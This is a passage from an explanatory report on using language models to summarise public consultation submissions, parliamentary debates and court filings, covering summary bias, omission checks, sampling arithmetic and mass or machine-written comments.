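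Since the two versions of each record contained the same facts, a consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model. A council using Gemma could have given women less care as a result, although Rickman measured language, not decisions. Both models date from 2024, but the test is still useful, and a court could adapt it for summaries of testimony.

Models can also state a claim more broadly than the evidence supports. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models tended to overgeneralise, for example by turning a finding about the people in one study into a statement about people in general. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts.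 The models overgeneralised more when they were asked to be accurate.

If a witness tells a committee that "tenants in two of the cities we surveyed waited over a year for repairs", a summary could easily state that "tenants wait over a year for repairs". The broader claim would help whichever side called the witness. An instruction to keep every number, place and date that limits a claim is easier to check than an instruction to be accurate.

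Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that roughly a quarter of the outputs from the models they tested changed the framing of the original, for example from negative to neutral. In an experiment with product reviews, people who read a model's summary said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for people who read the original review.

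Choosing a product is very different from voting on a bill or judging a case, because legislators and judges usually know more about the subject, hear from both sides and have more time. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a slanted summary of evidence changes their decisions. Researchers could test this with former legislators or retired judges by giving each half a summary with the same facts but a different emphasis.

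The way people write may also affect how a model summarizes them. The UK Department for Transport has warned that a model may do worse on responses written in poor English or slang, Computer Weekly reports. A model might also reduce an angry personal account to a mild phrase such as "raised concerns about service quality", which would be accurate but would hide the person's anger.

### Whose arguments models produce

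In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments on US federal rules and used some of them to test whose views language models reproduce. For 558 sets of proposals and comments, they gave models the proposed rule, asked how it should change, and compared the answers with the real comments. Without extra help, only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched one a commenter had made.

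When a model and a commenter addressed the same point, the researchers recorded whether they took the same side. Four of the five models agreed least with labour unions. GPT-5 agreed with unions 61% of the time and with industry 68%. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with unions 26% of the time and with government commenters 47%. Other commenters also tended to disagree with unions, so not all of this gap comes from the models.

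The models also argued differently from people:

| Share of all points made | GPT-5 mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural arguments | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Arguments about values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Arguments from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Outright opposition | 5.1% | 30.4% |

Telling a model to write as a union member did little to fix this. It changed the GPT models' agreement with real union comments by a few percentage points at most, and the Llama models' by 10 to 18. About three quarters of the unions' points concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'. Spangher and colleagues suggest that the formal language of a proposed rule makes the models write more like lawyers and officials, though they did not test this explanation.

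The models in these results generated comments rather than summarising them. A union's letter already contains the safety argument, so a model summarising it doesn't have to generate it. Spangher and colleagues expect summaries to show the same lean towards procedure, which is plausible but untested. Researchers could test this by having models summarise real union comments and comparing the share of points about safety in the comments and the summaries. If that share fell from 75% to 50%, the models would be adding a slant.

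The results apply more directly when staff ask a model to list likely themes using only the proposal, before any submissions arrive. The model then has to predict what people will care about, which is close to what the researchers tested. The list would probably have good headings for legal and procedural objections and poor ones for personal experience.

A list of categories can fit some groups better than others, even when researchers draw it up carefully. Spangher and colleagues sorted comments by main concern under eight named headings, such as economic cost and legal authority, and put everything else under "other". The "other" category held 3.9% of the concerns from law firms and 19.5% of those from individuals. A committee can look for the same pattern by checking whose comments end up in its own "other" category.

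### Three tests for slant

#### Swap the sides

Staff can write pairs of submissions that differ only in which side they take, with the same length, tone and quality of argument, and check whether the tool treats them alike. Suppose it correctly labels 95 of 100 opposing versions but only 80 of 100 supporting ones, and marks the rest as unclear. In a consultation with 5,000 people on each side, it would count 4,750 opponents and 4,000 supporters, so opponents would appear to lead by 54% to 46% among those whose views it marked as clear.

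The same method works for written summaries. In the delivery example, staff could change the numbers so that 60 residents support the ban and 37 shopkeepers oppose it. If the summary starts with the residents in both versions, its order doesn't depend on the numbers. A court could swap the parties' genders or nationalities where these are irrelevant to the case, and look for changes in words such as "claimed" and "explained".

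A difference in treatment doesn't prove that the tool is unfair. The New Zealand prompt would treat "regulation is fine" and "regulation is terrible" differently for a defensible reason, but someone should have to write that reason down.

#### Reorder the inputs

CAT shuffles responses because a response's position can affect how much attention the model gives it. Staff can test any tool for this effect by running it 30 times with the submissions in their original order and 30 times with them shuffled. The runs in the original order provide a baseline, since a model's answers can vary even when the input stays the same. If cost to shops is the first point in 28 of the 30 original runs but only 16 of the shuffled ones, its prominence depends partly on where the shopkeepers' letters appeared.

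To check whether the order of the briefs affects the summary of a motion, a clerk can generate one summary with the plaintiff's brief uploaded first and another with the defendant's first. If the two differ in a way that could matter, the judge should see both. Staff should also test the order of the labels in a prompt, since either "support" or "oppose" has to come first.

#### Compare models

Staff can run two or more models from different companies on the same submissions and read those where the models disagree, though this can take a lot of work. In *When Models Disagree*, the four models disagreed on 70% of the comments even with the expert list. At that rate, staff on the New Zealand consultation would have had to read about 16,000 submissions, or 267 hours of reading at a minute each. Reading only those where the models disagreed on stance or chose at least three different themes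 would have reduced this to about 4,800 submissions, or 80 hours.

Staff should also read some of the submissions the models agree on, since models trained on much of the same text may be biased in the same way.

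## Finding what a summary has left out

Comparing two models' summaries can reveal a difference in emphasis, but not a point that both leave out. Suppose a parliament receives 20,000 submissions on a bill to ban new gas boilers. Most are about heating costs and carbon emissions. One is from a hospital engineer, who points out that the bill's definition of "boiler" also covers equipment that makes steam to sterilise surgical instruments. Members would want to know this before they vote, but a summary could omit it in several ways.

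### How a point disappears

A two-page summary of 20,000 submissions has room for perhaps 20 points, and a model will tend to choose those that appear most often. Splitting the submissions into batches can make less common points even more likely to be left out. Even if 30 hospital engineers made the same point, and the software split the submissions at random into 40 batches of 500, most batches would contain the point once or not at all, so most batch summaries would probably leave it out.

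Merging can still hide a point that survives this stage. A theme called "impact on public buildings" might combine the engineer's warning with complaints about the cost of heating schools. The count for the theme would be correct, but readers would not think of operating theatres. In the Scottish trial of Consult, merging and editing removed most of the points that reviewers later found missing from the list of themes.

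A cut-off then removes points that are still too rare. The Department for Transport cites a suggestion by the research firm Savanta that a main theme should appear in at least 5% of responses. By that rule, a point would have to appear in 1,000 of 20,000 submissions to count as a main theme, and in more than 15,000 of those on the Treaty Principles Bill.

One possible remedy is to have the model count opinions before it writes. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), this can help larger models cover minority opinions better, but it works less consistently in smaller ones. It probably wouldn't keep the engineer's point in the summary, because that point would be counted only once.

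### Whether the middle of a long text still gets lost

Language models can overlook material in the middle of a long input. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested whether this affects summaries of debates. Five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then reconstructed what each speaker had said from the summary alone, and the researchers compared this reconstruction with the original speech.

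Summaries from four of the five models represented speakers in the middle of a debate less accurately. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured early speakers. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured late speakers and left out many of those in the middle entirely. GPT-5 was much less affected.

Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not reduce the bias, and it made GPT-5's summaries less accurate. A two-step method reduced the bias in all five models. The model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position and proposals, and then combined the results heading by heading. When submissions are split into large batches, by contrast, many speakers share a summary from the first step. The two-step method didn't remove two other gaps, which favoured English speakers and left-of-centre parties.

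Two tests from 2026 found smaller effects. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, hid the one document that answered a question among 19 others and varied its position. In English, the accuracy of GPT-5.2 varied by only 2.1 percentage points with the document's position, compared with 6.8 points for the very small model Qwen3-1.7B. This is encouraging for searching a file, where the question specifies what to find, but a model summarising the boiler submissions is not told to look for sterilisers.

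*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found that the order of articles made little difference when Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models summarised news. It measured this by counting the words each summary shared with another text, which is a poor way to detect omissions. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a made-up debate between three speakers. A similar word-overlap score fell from 0.86 to 0.69 when the summary left one speaker out, but to 0.07 when it covered all three in different words.

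On this evidence, order is a bigger worry with small models than with the strongest ones. That matters to courts and parliaments because they may choose to keep evidence confidential by running a small model on their own computers.

### How well summaries represent minority opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the largest test of whether summaries neglect unusual opinions. The study collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as health insurance, refugees and tipping. Each person answered only one question. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.

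A further 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions, read a summary and rated it from 1 to 5 on measures including representativeness, meaning how far the summary reflected their perspective. The researchers used 3,600 of these responses to train a small scoring model that predicts the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. They then had 18 models write summaries and scored each summary against every opinion it was supposed to cover.

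To study minority opinions, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI had changed people's lives. One way they identified minorities was to ask people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The other was to use software to pick out opinions with unusual content, and they also used the software on all ten original questions.

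| Who counted as a minority | Question | How much lower their representativeness score was |
|---|---|---|
| People who said their opinion was unusual | Tariffs | Up to 0.08 |
| People who said their opinion was unusual | AI in people's lives | About 0.02 |
| Opinions the software picked out | Tariffs | 0.03 |
| Opinions the software picked out | AI in people's lives | 0.04 |
| Opinions the software picked out | All ten | 0.036 |
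| Opinions picked at random, for comparison | All ten | 0.001 |

Across the ten questions, all 18 models, including strong ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, represented the unusual opinions less well, by 0.031 to 0.040. The order of the opinions made no consistent difference in the two models that the researchers checked for this.

The gap is consistent but small, about 0.3 of a point on the original scale from 1 to 5. Because it is an average, it could mean that summaries cover every unusual opinion slightly less well, or that they cover most of them properly and leave out a few, which would worry a committee much more.

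The scoring model is another weakness, because its predictions of representativeness correlated at only about 0.5 with people's ratings. It may also give unusual opinions lower scores since its training data contained few like them, which would look the same as a bias in the summaries. The researchers could check this by asking the people who wrote the unusual opinions to rate the summaries.

The people who thought they held a minority view and the people who made rare points were mostly different, with an overlap of less than 10%. For example, one person argued that tariffs would help restart conversations about race. Hardly anyone else said this, but the person did not think of it as a minority view. Asking people whether their point is unusual is therefore a poor way to find rare points.

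### Why frequency is the wrong test

Legislators have good reason to want to know how many people hold a view, but a count doesn't show whether that view should change the bill. If 12,000 people object to the cost of replacing a boiler, the 12,000th letter adds to the political pressure but probably not to anyone's understanding. The engineer's letter would justify an amendment even if nobody else mentioned sterilisers.

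Different groups also notice different problems. In the American comments that Spangher and colleagues studied, companies wrote mainly about cost, law firms about legal authority and unions about safety, and no single group raised all of the concerns. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 boiler submissions come from law firms, and all 100 warn that the bill conflicts with an existing energy law. If nobody else mentions the conflict, it appears in only 0.5% of submissions, so a summary that drops points made in fewer than 5% would leave it out.

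The alternative is to rank points by importance, but models disagree about what is important unless they have written criteria. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) had models grade how much individual facts from medical consultations mattered. Without written criteria, two leading models agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.18). Two models with written criteria reached 0.66, although they were a different pair grading different facts.

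For a bill, the criteria could include whether a point, if true, would change what a clause does or whom it affects. The condition "if true" is needed because a lone submission may be wrong. Staff can check the engineer's claim against the bill's definition in a few minutes, but only if they know about it.

### How many submissions to read

The simplest way to look for missing points is to read some submissions at random. If a point appears in 1% of submissions, each one has a 99% chance of not containing it. The chance that none of 299 submissions contains it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times, which is just under 5%. Reading 299 therefore gives a 95% chance of meeting the point at least once. For a point that appears in a share p of submissions, the number to read is:

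n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing 3 by the share gives nearly the same answer.

| Share of submissions that make the point | Number to read for a 95% chance of meeting it | Time at a minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours |

The total number of submissions makes little difference unless the sample is a large share of them. Reading 299 works about as well for 300,000 submissions as for 20,000, though slightly fewer are enough in a small consultation. In Haringey, about 20 of 1,287 responses mentioned alternatives to the council's planned cut. Staff would have needed to read about 180 responses, which would take three hours at a minute each, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that did.

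Reading submissions at random is a poor way to find a point that only one person makes. To have a 95% chance of reading the engineer's letter, staff would have to read 19,000 of the 20,000 submissions.

These figures also assume that readers recognise the point when they see it. If they overlook it one time in five, they need to read 373 submissions instead of 299. The 95% chance is also for finding one particular point. If there are 15 separate points that each appear in 1% of submissions, reading 299 gives only about a 47% chance of finding all of them. Raising that chance to 95% requires reading about 566 submissions.

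#### What a clean check can show

Staff can also check a finished summary or list of themes against a random sample, such as 300 of the 20,000 submissions, to see whether it covers the relevant points in each. If they find no misses, about 1% of all submissions, or 200, could still have a point missing, because a miss rate of 1% would produce a clean sample of 300 about one time in 20. If they find one miss, the rate could be as high as 1.6%, or about 315 submissions. Courts have the same difficulty when they look for urgent filings that their software has missed.

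#### Reading where rare points are likely

Staff can find more if they know where to look. Suppose ten of the 20,000 submissions contain a fact that should change the bill, and eight of them are among the 400 submissions from engineers, hospitals and other specialists. Staff who read 400 submissions at random have an 18% chance of finding at least one of the ten, while staff who read the 400 from specialists will find eight.

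The other two come from members of the public, so staff should still read a random sample of the rest. Submissions that fit no theme are another good place to look for omissions. When reviewers tested Consult, they put 4.5% of responses in this group.

### The Department for Transport's rule

The Department for Transport gives CAT's users a calculator that suggests how many responses to read before they approve a list of themes. Its developers simulated 200,000 consultations with different numbers of responses and themes. For each one, they simulated a person reading a random sample of responses and recorded whether the sample contained at least 95% of the themes, then fitted a formula to the results.

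The Department's worked example has 5,000 responses and 15 themes. Each theme appears in at least 5% of responses, and no response contains more than five themes. The calculator recommends reading 120 responses to be about 95% confident of seeing every theme. If the themes are independent and each appears in exactly 5% of responses, 111 would be enough, so the recommendation looks sound under the example's assumptions.

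The number is only a starting point. If the reviewers find themes that CAT missed, they keep reading until they judge that no new ones are appearing, which researchers call saturation. The Department treats when to stop as a matter of judgment, and reviewers can easily stop too soon. A point that appears in 1% of responses has about a 60% chance of being absent from the next 50 they read.

The rule's main limitation is that its results are sensitive to the 5% assumption, as the Department acknowledges. In the same consultation, a sample of 120 has about a 70% chance of including a point that 50 people made, and about an 11% chance of including one that five people made. The rule is therefore a reasonable way to check that no main themes are missing, but it is unlikely to find missing rare ones.

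#### The search for rare themes

CAT lists rare points separately as "golden insights". Reviewers can reword or drop these, and CAT then finds the responses that contain the ones they keep. CAT can also flag responses that show technical expertise, make a concrete proposal or describe a disabled person's perspective. For the boiler bill, flagging technical expertise might be the best chance of finding the engineer.

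The search produces a lot to read, so somebody still has to choose which insights a minister will see. In the consultation on booking driving tests, each question received about 25,600 responses, and the final lists averaged 16 main themes and 64 golden insights.

On that consultation, CAT's recall for golden insights was 100%, which means that reviewers added none to its list. This shows very little about what CAT missed, because if reviewers read 120 of the 25,600 responses to a question, they would have less than a 5% chance of seeing a point that ten people had made. The blind evaluation didn't score rare themes separately, so the share of them that CAT finds is unknown.

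The Department could measure this by having specialists read every response to one question and list the rare points that matter, then comparing their list with CAT's. A question with a few hundred responses would be enough for a first attempt.

### Estimating what two lists have missed

Two people who list points separately can estimate how many points they both missed. Suppose two clerks read the same evidence. The first lists 40 points, the second lists 35, and 28 are on both lists.

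The second clerk found 28 of the first clerk's 40 points, or 70%. If he also found 70% of all the points in the evidence, then his 35 points are 70% of the total, and the total is 50. The general formula is:

Estimated total = first list × second list ÷ points on both lists

The combined list contains 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 points, so about three are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. With lists this short the estimate is rough, and chance alone could put the number missing anywhere from none to about seven.

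A supervisor can use this method to decide whether to ask for another reading, though it can't identify the missing points. If only 14 points had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, so the combined list of 61 would be missing about 39.

Someone also has to decide when two differently worded points are the same. If that person fails to match eight of the 28 shared points, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimated total rises from 50 to 70. Missed matches are a particular problem when models choose their own labels, since the four models in *When Models Disagree* rarely used the same words.

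#### Why two similar models break the estimate

The calculation assumes that a point missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. Suppose the evidence contains 70 points, but 20 are in a badly scanned appendix that neither of two models can read. The models might still produce lists of 40 and 35 points, with 28 in common. The calculation would again estimate that three points are missing, when 23 are.

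Comparing two runs of the same model can be even more misleading. If the lists of 40 and 35 points share 34, the estimated total is 41, which is also the length of the combined list. Nothing would appear to be missing, whether the evidence contained 50 points or 500.

Several studies have found that models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

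The same researchers simulated employers who each used a model to choose a quarter of the applicants to interview. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interviews. Summaries may have a similar problem, because a second model is likely to leave out the same unusual points in a submission as the first.

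Newer studies had similar results. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model contributed as much to a forecast as about 1.4 independent forecasters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. All of these studies tested answers or predictions, and the results could be different for lists of points. But the studies give no reason to assume that two models are independent.

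A person and a model are a better pair because they are more likely to have different weaknesses, but both could still miss a point that is badly worded or buried in an appendix. A supervisor should therefore usually treat the estimate as a minimum, and read "about three missing" as "at least three".

Using several models can still help if staff keep every point that any of them listed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Combining the models' lists of points would keep a point that only one model listed, which a majority vote would discard, but it would also leave more mistakes for a person to remove.

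### Reading forwards and backwards

A check for omissions has to start with the source and look for each of its main points in the summary. Most checks start with the summary instead. The reader takes each sentence, follows the link to the source and decides whether the source supports it.

| | Forwards, from summary to source | Backwards, from source to summary |
|---|---|---|
| Start with | A sentence in the summary | A point in the source |
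| Ask | Does the source support this? | Where is this in the summary? |
| Finds | Fabrications | Omissions |
| Misses | Points the summary doesn't mention | Statements with no basis in the source |
| Amount of work depends on | The length of the summary | The length of the source |

The last row shows why people mostly check forwards. Checking a memo's 40 sentences against the exhibits takes an afternoon, while checking 800 pages of exhibits against the memo could take a week.

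#### Why asking "is anything missing?" doesn't work

Models are surprisingly bad at comparing a source with another model's summary and finding what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The best model had an average F1 of 0.71. When lines were added instead of removed, the three models tested found them with an F1 of at least 0.86, and almost perfectly in poems.

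Their explanation is that a model works by relating pieces of text to each other, and a gap contains no text to relate. Scores rose sharply when they put a marker wherever a line was missing. The models they tested are now out of date, and ordinary software can find deleted lines without AI. But that software can't compare a source with its summary, because a summary rewords the source.

Fox and colleagues tested this harder task in a 2026 study. They took accurate notes of medical consultations, removed one fact from some copies, and added or altered a fact in others. They had a model compare the notes with the transcripts, using eight designs. When a note contained an added or altered fact, the model scored it below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time. When a note was missing a fact, the model scored it lower 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

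Rewording the instruction, averaging eight answers and having software improve the prompt didn't solve the problem, but breaking the question into steps helped. The model first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one was in the note. This gave it something specific to look for, such as a penicillin allergy, instead of asking it whether anything was missing.

| Method | Share of notes with a missing fact that it flagged | Share of complete notes that it flagged by mistake |
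|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary check that gave a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Listing and checking in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking in one detailed prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

This is a real improvement, but it still leaves most omissions undetected. If 100 of 1,000 summaries were missing a fact, the most sensitive method would flag 37 of those 100, miss the other 63, and wrongly flag 56 complete summaries. Passing such a check is therefore weak evidence that a summary is complete.

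Both of the better methods failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note, which is less serious because a careful reader could still find it. In the ordinary checks, the model answered without reasoning first, so an institution that allows time for reasoning may get better results. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages also missed most omissions, catching only about a quarter to a third of them, roughly the same share as for other errors.

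#### Backward checks for committees and courts

The medical notes were meant to record nearly everything important in a short conversation, but a summary of 20,000 submissions or an 800-page court file must leave out most of the material. A complete backward check would find thousands of omissions, nearly all harmless, so starting with a short list of points that matter is more practical.

Whoever makes the list should write it before reading the summary, which may otherwise shape their idea of what matters, as Consult's labels may have influenced its reviewers. For the boiler bill, two staff members could each read the 400 specialist submissions and list every claim that would change what a clause does. Someone else would then look for each claim in the summary and mark it as present, merged into something broader, or absent. Without the "merged" category, a checker who sees "impact on public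 buildings" might count the point about sterilisers as present.

For oral evidence, a clerk can copy the method Cunningham and colleagues used to test debate summaries. She reads only the summary, writes down what each witness argued, and then compares her notes with the transcript. If she has nothing to write for a witness, the summary has left that person out. This works only if the summary names the witnesses, so a committee has good reason to require names.

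Courts often already have a list to check a summary against, because in many American courts each side in a motion for summary judgment has to file a numbered statement of the facts it relies on. If the two statements contain 140 facts, a law clerk can look for each one in the AI-written memo in two or three hours and tell the judge which are missing. In the age discrimination case, the worker's lawyer would probably have listed the remark about "younger legs", so the clerk would find that it was missing from the memo. A plaintiff without a lawyer may not have listed it, and the clerk would then have to read the supervisor's testimony and make the list herself.

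## Mass campaigns, machine-written submissions and hidden instructions

Counting themes and reading a random sample both treat each submission as one person's separate contribution, but many aren't. A campaign may give thousands of people the same letter to send, a chatbot may write the letter, and a submission may contain text aimed at the model that will summarise it.

How a summary should handle copies of a letter depends on whether its readers want to find arguments or gauge opinion. A second copy adds no new argument, but it shows that one more person cared enough to send it. In RNZ's *The David Seymour ‘bots’ debate* (2025), David Wilson, the Clerk of New Zealand's House of Representatives, describes a practice that serves both purposes: staff group identical submissions, then tell the committee how many there were and what they said.

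American agencies have to answer significant comments no matter how few people make them, and Marcum and Paine point out that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider the number of comments. A contributor to the Center for Progressive Reform argues that agencies should take mass expressions of public preference more seriously. That argument is stronger for legislatures, because their members are elected.

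### Ten thousand submissions, nine thousand from one template

Suppose a committee receives 10,000 submissions on a bill to let shops open on public holidays. Of these, 9,000 use a campaign's template that makes three arguments against the bill. The other 1,000 are individually written letters, 600 in support and 400 opposed, which together make 17 further arguments.

| What staff count | Against the bill | For the bill |
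|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 9,400 (94%) | 600 (6%) |
| Distinct texts | 401 (40%) | 600 (60%) |
| Distinct arguments | 11 | 9 |

Every row is accurate, but a summary that removed the duplicates and then reported 60% support would be badly misleading, because it would count 9,000 people as one. Counting themes by the number of people who raise them can instead give the campaign too much weight. If 400 of the people who wrote their own letters mention childcare for shop staff, that is 40% of them but only 4% of all submissions. A rule that drops themes below 5% would remove childcare from the summary only because the campaign increased the total number of submissions.

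The committee needs to know both how many submissions opposed the bill and how many different arguments the submissions made. A summary could read, for example, "Of 10,000 submissions, 9,400 opposed the bill, including 9,000 that used one template. Together the submissions made 20 different arguments, three of them in the template."

Real consultations can be even more lopsided. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on certain long-lasting chemicals in drinking water in 2023, it received about 122,200 comments, of which about 120,500 were mass mailings, according to Cadmus' *Artificial Intelligence for Processing Public Comments* (2026). The remaining 1,700 or so were few enough for staff to read every one. Another agency used software to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones, according to Revesz's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024).

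### Deciding when two submissions are the same

Ordinary software can find exact copies, but many people edit a template before they send it. Duncan Webb, a New Zealand MP who sat on the committee for the Treaty Principles Bill, told RNZ that nobody has to read 500 identical submissions, but that 500 postcards with three handwritten sentences each are 500 individual thoughts. Jordan Williams of the Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group that has built submission tools, said that treating similar submissions as identical is undemocratic. He wants officials to use AI to pick out the unique points.

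If 300 of the 9,000 template users in the example added a sentence of their own, software could strip out the template's wording and show staff only those 300 additions. Reading them at 20 seconds each would take less than two hours.

Some templates are harder to recognise. According to the Ministry for Regulation, New Zealanders opposing the Regulatory Standards Bill used a list of 100 ready-made sentences. There are more than 75 million ways to choose five sentences from 100, so thousands of people could submit different selections without writing anything. To detect submissions built from such a list, software has to compare them sentence by sentence.

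Smith (2026) explains in *Written Questions* that the UK House of Commons Table Office gained an AI feature in May 2026 that lists earlier written questions at least 80% similar to a new one. Staff then review these to decide whether the rules on questions already answered apply. A person has to decide because two questions about prison places, for example, may differ only in the year and still need different answers. Smith does not say how many duplicates the tool misses.

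### The grant rule and its 500,000 comments

In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule that would let political appointees decide which research the US government funds. McKenzie (2026) reported that the official total was 496,769 comments when the comment period closed on 13 July. News outlets rounded this to half a million.

*No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (Haddad and Marcum, 2026) showed that anyone could inflate such a total. Commenters who attached a file could enter how many people their comment represented, up to 999,999, and the website added that number to the count. When Haddad and Marcum tried this on another notice, its total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. They concluded that the true figure for the grant rule was probably close to the 50,000 or so comments already posted.

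That estimate was also wrong. By October the site showed 164,654 posted comments, according to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026). The press had reported about three times that number, and the analysts had estimated about a third of it. The agency that runs the site removed the question from the form on 4 September but did not correct the old totals. For example, a maintenance order for one Airbus model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted.

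A large gap between the number of comments received and the number posted doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because the EPA posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. It received 121,798 comments on its recent rule on protected waters and posted 2,095. A model that read only the posted comments would count each mass-mailed letter once and miss most of the people who sent it. Every count should be labeled as covering comments received, comments posted or distinct texts.

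Removing the question also makes more work for everyone, because a campaign that wants a high count then has to send each supporter to the website separately. One reader of the July post had audited claims of this kind from 2005 to 2020 and found no inflated numbers from established organisations. To avoid the extra work, he suggested letting only registered organisations file their supporters' comments in bulk.

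Supporters of the grant rule relied on form letters far more than opponents did. In *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) used a language model to classify the roughly 51,000 comments posted by 9 July and found that 94% opposed the rule and 6% supported it. Form letters from 210 campaigns made up 16% of the total. One form letter supplied about 2,500 of the 2,900 supportive comments, while one in eight opposing comments came from a campaign. Without form letters, opposition would rise to about 99%.

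Marcum and Haddad give no error rate for these labels. Mistakes could hardly reverse such a large majority, but they could distort the count of supporters. If the model mislabelled 1% of the roughly 42,000 individually written opposing comments as supportive, it would add about 420 false supporters to about 400 real ones. More than 110,000 comments appeared after the analysis, and the balance among them may be different.

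### New Zealand's dispute over bots

About 88% of the submissions on New Zealand's proposed Regulatory Standards Bill opposed it. David Seymour, the minister behind the Bill, told RNZ that this figure reflected "bots" generating "fake" submissions. He gave no evidence, and later said he had meant online campaigns that produce unrepresentative samples.

His officials had briefed him on this in February 2025. The Ministry for Regulation said then that many submissions relied wholly or largely on templates but appeared to be genuine submissions from members of the public. An initial analysis of email addresses had found no evidence of spam bots. When someone later requested any information supporting a claim that bots had created 99.5% of the submissions, the ministry replied that none existed, and it also had no definition of a bot.

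Analyzing email addresses is a fairly weak test because it may expose a batch of invented accounts, but probably not one person using several ordinary addresses. Even so, all the published evidence suggests real people using templates.

Seymour's later explanation is true of every consultation. People who write without a campaign's help aren't a random sample of the public either, so a minister who wants to know what share of the country opposes a bill needs a survey. But an unrepresentative set of submissions can still include valid objections from real people.

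The ministry may have missed some of these objections, because it looked for reasons mainly in the 939 submissions that staff read by hand, which contained 34.4% of all the text. If someone added a short personal paragraph to a template, their submission would have counted towards the total, but staff may never have considered the paragraph as an argument.

### American guidance on mass comments

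The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements to how other agencies work, adopted a recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments in June 2021, according to the Free State Foundation (2021). Under the recommendation, agencies should welcome identical comments as a single comment with many signatures, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*. It also encourages agencies to say more directly which comments would help them most, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021). This takes almost no effort, and if a campaign knew an agency wanted local cost figures, it could ask its supporters for them.

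A bill based on ACUS's work passed the House of Representatives in May 2024 but did not become law. It would have let agencies post a representative sample of mass comments if they also published how many they received, according to a supporter's speech in Vote Smart's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*. The sponsor reintroduced the bill in July 2026, and the Office of Congressman Clay Higgins describes it as requiring agencies to verify that humans submit the comments. The committee's amended text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), adds that the bill should not be read as discouraging mass comments. The committee approved it 24 to 19, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

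ACUS is studying how agencies process comments, including their use of AI and contractors, and published a request for information on 26 October 2026. Its members will not consider recommendations until December 2027 or June 2028, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), so agencies will be using these tools for at least another year before ACUS gives any advice.

### Submissions written with AI

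Revesz, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, gives the example of someone new to rulemaking who uses AI to help draft a comment. Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* describes a very different case, in which broadband companies funded millions of comments to create a false impression of public opposition to net neutrality rules. That deception was the fraud, regardless of what software produced the text.

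A filter for machine-written text can't distinguish fake submissions from those of real people who used a chatbot to help them write. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 submissions are machine-written fakes, and that another 1,500 come from people who used a chatbot because they have dyslexia, find typing painful or are writing in their third language. A perfect detector would flag all 2,000, and 75% of those would be from real people. Actual detectors are much less accurate. One flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Californian court complaints. No legislature or agency appears to have published an error rate for such a filter on submissions.

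Discarding flagged submissions would therefore exclude many of the people who most needed help writing theirs. The Free Press statement made a similar point about mass comments, insisting that agencies must not treat comments from the public like fraudulent ones.

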